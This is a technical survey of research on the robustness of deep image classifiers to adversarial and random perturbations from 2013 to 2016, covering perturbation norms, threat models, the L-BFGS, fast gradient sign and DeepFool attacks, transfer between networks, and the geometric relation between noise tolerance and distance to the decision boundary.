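# Robustness of deep networks to adversarial and random input perturbations, 2013 to 2026

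## Perturbations, distances and measures of robustness

A deep neural network is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when something disturbs its input or the network itself. Research on robustness grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for people to see could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation, usually written δ, is the difference between the altered input and the original. Classifiers that fail on adversarial examples mostly cope with random noise of equal or greater size, and much of the research aims to measure and explain that contrast.

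### Inputs, layers and gradients

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey-scale image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a vector of h × w brightness values between 0 and 1. A colour image has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so papers give the size of a change as a fraction such as 8/255. A sound recording is also a list of numbers, which give the height of the waveform at successive instants, often 16,000 per second.

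Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each a grey-scale image of 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and a typical network takes them in at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

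The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of constants (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \sigma(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The most common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs $a_i$ are the layer's activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which that answer changes.

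Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. The usual one for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the first class in the example is correct, the loss is about 0.41; if the second is, it is about 1.41. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each number in some set increases, and there are two sets to choose from. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, put the two problems side by side. With θ for the weights and biases, x for the input and y for its correct label, they are

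$$\text{training: } \min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss on fixed data. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and instead follows the gradient with respect to the input to increase the loss, staying inside a set Δ of changes that count as small. The same backward pass computes both gradients, so anyone with the tools to train a network can also use them to attack it.

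### Where a disturbance enters, and how it is chosen

A perturbation can be applied to a network's input, activations or weights. Perturbing the weights, unlike perturbing the input, changes the network itself and can cause errors on unmodified inputs. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats control of the test data and control of the model as separate capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) likewise places an attacker who flips bits in the stored weights outside the problem that defences against adversarial examples aim to solve. Random perturbation of activations or weights, called internal noise, has a separate literature.

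The other distinction is how the perturbation is chosen. Random noise comes from a probability distribution without regard to the model, while an adversary searches for the change that does the most harm. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an intermediate case, semi-random noise, which is the worst change within a randomly chosen subspace of the input space. The two distinctions are independent, and combining them gives six cases.

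| Place | Chosen at random | Chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera noise, static on a recording | Adversarial example |
| Activations | Electrical noise in analogue hardware | Worst-case change to a hidden layer |
| Weights | Imprecise storage of weights on a chip | Selected bits flipped in memory |

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns whether a worst-case example exists, from random robustness, which concerns how probable it is that predictions hold under perturbation. High random robustness is little evidence of adversarial robustness. Carlini and his co-authors give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an adversary may find it directly.

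### How large a perturbation is

Three distances dominate the literature. For a perturbation with entries δ₁ to δₙ, the general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, the Lp distance is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, called the L2 distance. As p approaches infinity, it becomes L∞, the largest change to any one value. L0 is the number of values changed, though Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, so a pixel altered in all three colour channels counts once.

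The three can rank the same changes differently. Turning one pixel of a grey-scale image from black to white has an L0 of 1, an L2 of 1 and an L∞ of 1, the largest possible. Now change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, up or down. L∞ is only 0.031, but L0 is 1,024 pixels, which is all of them, and the L2 length is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

Changing every value by the same amount produces an L2 distance seven times as large on a 150,528-value ImageNet input as on a 3,072-value input, because the ImageNet input has 49 times as many values and the distance grows with the square root of that number. An L2 distance is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the input.

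Suppose independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 8/255 is added to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The L2 norm of the noise varies little because it combines so many terms, and nearly every draw falls between 1.67 and 1.81. This is about as large as the L2 norm of a perturbation that moves each value by exactly 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss. The noise affects a classifier much less, because it pushes some values in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one, and most of the effect cancels.

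*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) reports accuracy under both random and adversarial perturbations for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified 94.38% of unaltered test images correctly. With noise drawn uniformly from −8/255 to 8/255 for each input value, average accuracy was 91.31%. Under an attack confined to the same range, it was 1.25%. The attack could use an L2 length of up to 1.74, compared with about 1.0 for the noise, but that difference is small beside a gap of 90 percentage points. The average somewhat overstates the network's robustness to noise, since only 79.17% of the images were classified correctly under at least 99% of the noise.

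None of these distances measures what a person sees. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, had volunteers increase a change to a photograph step by step until it first looked different from the original, and analysed the answers of 42 of them. For a picture of a macaw, a change in the direction found by an attack became noticeable at a median L2 length of about 1,049 on the 0 to 255 scale, while a change that moved every value by the same amount towards mid-grey became noticeable only at about 4,402. In a picture of a cat, participants noticed changes to 288 red values at a median of 37 steps each when the values lay around the eyes, and at 62 when they were scattered. Changes that alter the same number of values by the same amount have equal length for every p, so the cat result counts against the whole family of distances.

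These distances also handle geometric changes poorly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people barely notice but which is a large change by any of these distances. There are still practical reasons to keep them. They are exact and make results comparable, and Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against small changes of this kind will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Success against the small changes is a much less reliable sign of success against realistic ones.

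### What an attacker wants, knows and may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attack is untargeted if the attacker wants any wrong answer and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder, especially on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack succeeds with any of 999 wrong classes, including one that closely resembles the correct class.

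NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, made with little or none. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker can usually submit inputs and see either the model's scores or, in the harder case, only its final label. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the resulting inputs on the target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models.

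Researchers testing a defence normally assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the defence. This assumption comes from cryptography, where a system does not count as safe if its safety depends on keeping its design secret. An attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. A model that withstands every white-box attack within some limit also withstands every black-box attack within it, but withstanding every black-box attack does not guarantee that a model will withstand every white-box attack.

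An attacker's capability is usually defined by a distance and a radius, and both matter when judging whether an attack has refuted a claim. Suppose a defence is claimed to withstand changes of L2 length up to 1.5. An attack that moves each value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.1 can produce a change of L2 length 5.5. If it succeeds with a change that large, it may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim.

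### Robust accuracy and its bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy as the share that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within a stated radius. For CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255 in L∞. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at that radius.

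A related measure is the length of the minimal perturbation, the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer. This length is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. A correctly classified image is robust at a given radius if that distance is greater than the radius, so the distances for all images determine robust accuracy at any radius.

Checking every allowed perturbation is infeasible. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could change only in whole steps of 1/255, up to eight in either direction, there would be 17 to the power 3,072 perturbations, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Researchers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images still classified correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but if the attacks fail, a better one might still succeed. The published figure is thus an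 upper bound on true robust accuracy, and new attacks can only lower it.

A verification method tries to prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the network's answer. The share of images for which it succeeds is a lower bound on the share that are robust. A failed proof is as ambiguous as a failed attack. According to the survey *SoK* (2020), either the image is not robust or the method is too loose to show that it is.

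Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of MNIST networks under perturbation, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.1. They compared their verifier with projected gradient descent, a strong attack that repeatedly steps up the gradient of the loss and brings the result back within the limit. On one network, the attack left 95.89% of the test images correctly classified. The verifier found a proof of robustness or a counterexample for every image, giving an exact figure of 95.62%, so the attack had missed a few adversarial examples. On another network, the attack left 88.49% correctly classified. The verifier ran out of time on many of that network's images and could only place the true figure between 69.19% and 85.64%.

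The size of a successful attack's perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the distances found by a leading attack with proved minima on an MNIST network of fewer than 100 hidden units. Where the proofs finished, the attack's L∞ distances were on average within about 12% of the minimum, but in many individual cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. The attack uses gradient descent to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty for not yet producing the wrong answer, and gradient descent can settle in a local minimum.

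## The first adversarial examples and the linear explanation, 2013 to 2015

By 2013 deep networks were the best image classifiers, and researchers assumed that a network that did well on new images would also be stable close to its training images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, spelled out the assumption that the network should give the correct class a high probability within a small enough radius of a training image. The assumption seemed safe because a change too small to see does not alter what an image shows.

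*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, dates the first research on evading spam filters and malware detectors to between 2004 and 2006. Some security researchers came to expect non-linear classifiers to be harder to evade than linear ones. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient of a classifier's score to disguise malicious PDF files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file almost always got it past a linear classifier. Neural networks were harder to evade, mainly because their scores were nearly flat away from the boundary, which left the attack no slope to follow. The same method made a linear classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7, but people could easily see the changes to the digits, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples*.

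### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues looked for changes that people could not see. They wanted the shortest perturbation that would make a network f give a chosen wrong answer t:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The second condition keeps every value within the legal range of brightness. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead, under the same limit on brightness:

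$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\|_2 + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, t)$$

The loss is low when the network answers t. A small c can produce a needlessly large change and a large c can produce one too weak to alter the answer, so they repeated the search for different values of c. Each search used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps the variables within set limits. This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but a deep network's loss is not.

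On MNIST they attacked softmax classifiers with no hidden layers, sigmoid networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input). On photographs they attacked AlexNet, whose 2012 ImageNet results had drawn many researchers to deep learning, and QuocNet, which had about a billion weights and was trained on images from YouTube. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

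Szegedy et al. (2013) measured the size of a change as its L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values, which is roughly the change to a typical value. The average change was 0.058 for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an L2 length of about 1.6. For AlexNet it was 0.0065 over 64 images, less than two of the 255 brightness steps, and the network classified all the altered photographs printed in the paper as ostriches. The attack still works on later networks. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, ran it for 100 steps on ResNet-50, which then labelled both a goldfish and a chameleon as a Siamese cat with 99.9% confidence.

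Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial changes with random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the average adversarial change, caused the 100-unit network to misclassify 5% of images. At a standard deviation of 1, the whole distance from black to white, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. The small size of these changes matters more than the zero accuracy, which is expected because the attack searches until it succeeds.

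### Transfer between networks

More surprisingly, an adversarial example made for one network often fooled another. To measure this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then tested all three networks on the examples made for A. The table shows each network's error rate.

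| Change to the images | Size | A | B (same data, other layer sizes) | C (other data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the changes transferred weakly to C, whose error was 5.9%, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size. The attack stops just past A's boundary, and C's boundary is in a slightly different place, so a change that crosses the first may not cross the second. Enlarging the same changes by about 60% raised C's error to 43%, while noise of that size had almost no effect. The direction of the changes therefore transferred between networks much better than their exact size.

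Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet lie close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers have zero total length but lie arbitrarily near every real number. They suspected that the strong non-linearity of deep networks created these pockets of adversarial inputs. The guess fits the noise results, since a random draw would almost never land in a pocket. It does not explain why networks trained on different data should have pockets in the same places.

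### The fast gradient sign method

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long search with one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Each input value moves by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. An L∞ limit allows every value to move by up to ε, so even a value with a tiny gradient should move the full distance.

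In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then added a perturbation with ε set to 0.007, the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image on the scale GoogLeNet used. The network labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the method raised a softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%.

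These changes are large compared with the one in the panda example. Changing all 784 values of an MNIST image by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 7.0, more than four times the average that L-BFGS needed on the 100-unit network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that 0.25 was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. They had also rescaled the CIFAR-10 images, so their 0.1 is not directly comparable with the now usual limit of 8/255. The error rates show that one step is often enough to cause a misclassification, but not that it finds the shortest perturbation.

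### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from an explanation that turned the earlier guess around: networks fail because they are too linear. Take a model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. A perturbation changes the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

when no value may move by more than ε. The change reaches this maximum if every δᵢ equals ε times the sign of wᵢ, because every term of the sum is then positive. If the weights have an average size of m, the shift is εmn. The limit ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to their number.

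Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, and ε is 8/255. Then

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Each value contributes at most about 0.0003. With random signs, the same changes would typically shift the score by only 0.017, because their sum would grow with the square root of n.

A shift of 0.96 in the score changes the answer only if the score starts close enough to the decision threshold. In a two-class logistic model, the shift can lower a probability of 60% to 36%, but it lowers a probability of 95% only to 88%. For this kind of model, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on digits attacked at ε = 0.25.

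Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and engineers tune sigmoid networks so that their units stay mostly on the steep, nearly linear part of the curve. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied the perturbation size ε along the attack direction for one MNIST digit, the logits of a maxout network changed in a nearly piecewise linear way, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples occurred only in isolated pockets, the wrong answers would have appeared only at scattered values of ε.

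### The first practical adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training and brought the test error of a small MNIST network below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone. Their procedure was too slow for wider use because each example needed its own L-BFGS search. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack, which let them make new examples against the current network at every update. They trained on the average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its attacked version.

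For a maxout network on MNIST, adversarial training reduced the error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network with a better stopping rule averaged 0.782% over five runs. Error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. The test used the same attack as the training, so it provides little evidence of resistance to stronger ones.

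As controls, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images in which each pixel was shifted by +ε or −ε at random, and another on images with noise drawn uniformly between those limits. Under the one-step attack, the networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, hardly different from the rate after ordinary training. The linear argument predicts this result, because random noise rarely includes the changes that do harm. Averaging twelve networks did not help much either, since an attack on the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

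### How well the linear explanation holds up

The linear explanation is most successful at explaining transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool others. If the effect depends on a perturbation's dot product with the gradient, then perturbations in many directions will work, and networks that have learned similar functions will be vulnerable to many of the same ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that different networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and to an RBF network, whose units respond only near learned centres. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues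 acknowledged that linearity did not account for all of the shared mistakes.

Later work on a larger network partly supported the claim. More linearity helped adversarial examples transfer, but only if the network still classified well. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, removed the ReLUs from the later layers of a CIFAR-10 network and used it to attack other networks. With a multi-step attack at ε = 0.03, the share of examples that a wide ResNet misclassified rose from 64.3% to 91.4% after the best amount of retraining. Without retraining, examples from a one-step attack transferred less often than those from the original network (28.7% against 39.5%), because removing the ReLUs had reduced the network's accuracy and a poor classifier has gradients unlike those of its targets.

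The linear explanation's argument about dimension is weaker. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original score w · x also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio between the shift caused by the perturbation and the score need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 50 times as many, and trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at both sizes. Fooling the classifier on 99% of digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, and the perturbations looked equally strong.

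They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so changing its output required recoloring the right half, which also changes the class for a human observer. Linearity in many dimensions is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had written.

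Dimension can still matter despite this objection. In the enlarged digits, the weights line up with the same strokes as before, so the score grows as fast as the attack's effect. Where weights and inputs are unrelated, the terms of w · x partly cancel and the score grows more slowly. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analyzed this second case for a two-layer network with random weights and an input of d values whose length is √d. They proved that, with high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is then enough to flip the sign of the output, and the size of that step relative to the input shrinks as 1/√d. *Adversarial Examples in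 Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers.

Both proofs concern untrained networks, and the pattern they describe does not always hold after training. Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained on one-step examples resist one-step attacks but still fail when the attacker takes several steps. The one-step method also failed on speech recognisers.

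Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the linearity of ReLU networks directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions, and they computed every region crossed by the straight line from an image to its one-step adversarial example. This line crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Along it, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average. They concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

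That conclusion is too strong. The attack requires only that the slope along its path stay positive on average, and the gradient can change a great deal in other directions without affecting that slope. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) points to plots of the neighbourhoods of CIFAR-10 images, taken in the plane of the attack direction and one random direction, in which the decision boundary is close to a straight line. The measurements do rule out the literal reading, in which an image and its adversarial example share one linear region.

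Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines in input space. These networks were harder to fool despite being more linear, which counts against excessive linearity as the cause of the vulnerability. The reason may be that the shift equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a linear function with small weights is very stable. Approximate linearity helps explain why a single step finds a harmful change, but the change can be small only because the gradient is large compared with the margin between the classes. The linear argument doesn't explain why ordinary training produces weights that make the gradient this large, a question that later explanations address.

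## Random noise and the distance to the decision boundary, 2015 to 2016

In 2015 and 2016, researchers at EPFL and their collaborators restated the linear argument geometrically and used it to derive a formula comparing the sizes of random noise and adversarial perturbations. To change a classifier's answer, random noise must typically have an L2 length about √d times that of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, where d is the number of input values.

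### A flat boundary

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, studied linear classifiers, whose decision boundary is a flat hyperplane. Suppose an image lies at distance r from such a boundary. Let n be the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary, and v a direction of length 1 drawn at random. Moving a distance t along v brings the image closer to the boundary by only t(v · n), so the image reaches it when

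$$t = \frac{r}{|v \cdot n|}$$

The absolute value is needed because the move can go in either direction along v. The squares of v's d components add up to 1 whatever perpendicular axes are used, and a random draw favours no axis, so (v · n)² averages 1/d. The component of v towards the boundary is therefore typically about 1/√d, and t is about √d × r. The rest of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and does not affect the answer.

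The factor √d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 388 for an ImageNet input, which has 150,528. If the minimal perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 0.2 and is spread evenly, it changes each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Random noise 55 times as long changes a typical value by about 51 steps.

The factor varies widely between draws because v · n is approximately Gaussian and often falls close to zero. With 3,072 values, one random direction in ten reaches the boundary at less than 34 times the minimal perturbation, and another one in ten reaches it only beyond 440 times. If the length of the noise is fixed and half of the draws point away from the boundary, noise 55 times as long as the minimal perturbation crosses the boundary in about 16% of draws, and noise of half that length crosses in about 2%. At ten times the minimal perturbation,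 fewer than one draw in 50 million crosses.

Fawzi and colleagues defined a classifier's tolerance of noise as the greatest length a random perturbation can have while its probability of changing the classifier's answer stays at or below a chosen level. For a level of 1%, they proved that a linear classifier's tolerance is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its answer. The Gaussian approximation gives a factor of 0.43√d.

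They then measured both quantities on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin. One task was to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to a length of 1. The linear machine's minimal perturbation averaged 0.08, but it tolerated noise of length 0.97, almost as long as the image. The ratio is about 12, which matches 0.43√784. For photographs of aeroplanes and cars the two lengths were 0.04 and 0.94, and the ratio of about 24 matches 0.43√3072. The proof did not cover machines with curved boundaries, given by polynomials of degree 2 and 3, but their ratios were nearly the same, at 10 to 11 on the digits and 22 to 24 on the photographs. The result also offered an explanation for the gap that Szegedy and colleagues had seen in neural networks.

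### Semi-random noise

In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues extended the analysis to non-linear classifiers and to semi-random noise, which is the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The adversary can only move along a random line when m = 1, and is unrestricted when m equals the input dimension d.

For a flat boundary, the best move inside the subspace follows the projection of n onto it. The projection keeps m of the d equal shares of n's squared length, so its own length is about √(m/d). The shortest perturbation in the subspace that changes the answer therefore has length

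$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \times r$$

An adversary confined to a random 1% of the dimensions (m = 0.01d), or 1,505 of 150,528 on ImageNet, needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the minimal one. The minimal perturbation is so short that one ten times as long may still be invisible in a complex photograph. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore be dangerous if an adversary controls the rest.

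This factor is also much more predictable than the factor for pure noise, because the squared length of the projection is a sum of m random terms. For 1,000 classes, flat boundaries and m = 1,505, the first theorem in the 2016 paper guarantees that the factor lies between 9.2 and 11.0 with 98% probability. For m = 1, the guaranteed range is unavoidably wide.

### How much a boundary may curve

Deep networks do not have flat boundaries, so the second theorem limits how sharply a boundary may bend. Fawzi and colleagues measured bending by fitting balls against the boundary. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they took the largest ball that touches it there and stays on one side, and used the smaller of the results for the two sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary accepts balls of any size, so its curvature is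 zero. The theorem requires

$$\kappa \, r \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta} \cdot \frac{m}{d}$$

where ζ depends on m and on the probability with which the result is to hold, and is close to 1 once m reaches several hundred. Under this condition the shortest perturbation in the subspace is still √(d/m) × r, to within a factor of 0.875 below and 1.45 above, apart from a further correction that is small when m is large.

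The ratio m/d appears in the condition because random noise moves the input a long way sideways before it reaches the boundary. A boundary of curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about κs²/2 at a sideways distance s. If the minimal perturbation has size r, random noise moves the input sideways by about √d × r, so the departure is about κdr²/2. The calculation that assumes a flat boundary fails once this departure is comparable with r, which happens when the radius of curvature is around d/2 times r, or about 1,500 times r for CIFAR-10.

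If the boundary is strongly curved, random noise can reach it at a smaller or larger distance than the law predicts. For example, an image with 3,072 values may lie inside a ball-shaped class region whose radius is 30 times the minimal perturbation. A typical random direction then reaches the boundary at about 7 times the minimal perturbation, instead of the 55 the law predicts. If the image is at the exact centre of the ball, the boundary is equally far away in every direction, and random noise does as much harm as an attack of the same size. If the wrong class occupies the ball and the image lies outside it, most random directions miss the ball unless its radius is thousands of times the minimal perturbation, so the classifier tolerates even more noise than the law predicts.

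The curvature condition applies separately to the boundary between each pair of classes. Applying it to the combined boundary would rule out nearly every classifier, because that boundary usually has a sharp corner where three classes meet, even when the classifier is linear. Boundaries with distant classes do not have to meet the condition.

For pure random noise, the theorem requires a much flatter boundary than the rough argument suggests. With m = 1 and a guarantee of 80%, ζ is about 1,100, so a CIFAR-10 boundary would need a radius of curvature more than 16 million times the minimal perturbation. The requirement is this strict because the guarantee must cover random directions almost parallel to the boundary, which meet it only very far away. The theorem therefore proves much more about real networks under semi-random noise with a fairly large m than under pure random noise.

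### DeepFool and the test on real networks

To test the formula, the researchers had to estimate the minimal perturbation for thousands of images. They adapted the attack from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the nearest boundary of that approximation and moves the image there. It repeats these steps from the new point until the predicted class changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the decision boundary.

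For a two-class score f, each step is

$$-\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes such a step for every wrong class and takes the shortest. The method is greedy and may overestimate the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, against 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack, and took 1.1 seconds each to compute instead of more than 50. On GoogLeNet they averaged 0.19%, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The GoogLeNet comparison favours DeepFool because it uses L2 length, while the sign method works to an L∞ limit.

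Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks, each on 1,000 images, with a new random subspace for each image. LeNet is a small convolutional network, while VGG-F and VGG-19 are much larger and were trained on ImageNet. The table gives the size of the shortest perturbation found in the subspace as a multiple of the minimal perturbation, with the standard deviation across images.

| Network and images | m = d/16 (predicted: 4) | m = d/100 (predicted: 10) |
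|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 10.5 ± 3.4 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 11.0 ± 1.9 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 10.4 ± 0.6 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 10.4 ± 0.8 |

The averages are within 10% of the prediction. Chance accounts for most of the spread on MNIST. A hundredth of the dimensions there is only about eight, and a perfectly flat boundary would give a standard deviation of about 3.3. DeepFool's errors probably matter little, because the table divides one estimated distance by another and overestimates of both would largely cancel out.

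However, the experiments stop at m = d/100 and do not measure pure random noise over a test set. For that case, Fawzi and colleagues showed a single photograph of a cauliflower, which VGG-F labelled an artichoke after each of three perturbations. The random noise was easy to see, the worst-case perturbation in a ten-dimensional subspace was much fainter, and the minimal perturbation was fainter still.

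The evidence on curvature was also indirect, because the worst curvature of a boundary in so many dimensions is hard to compute. They plotted the boundary in planes containing the minimal perturbation and one random direction. It was nearly straight except at corners where two boundaries met. The curvature in one plot satisfied the theorem's condition for m as small as d/1000, but a random plane is unlikely to contain the directions in which the boundary bends most.

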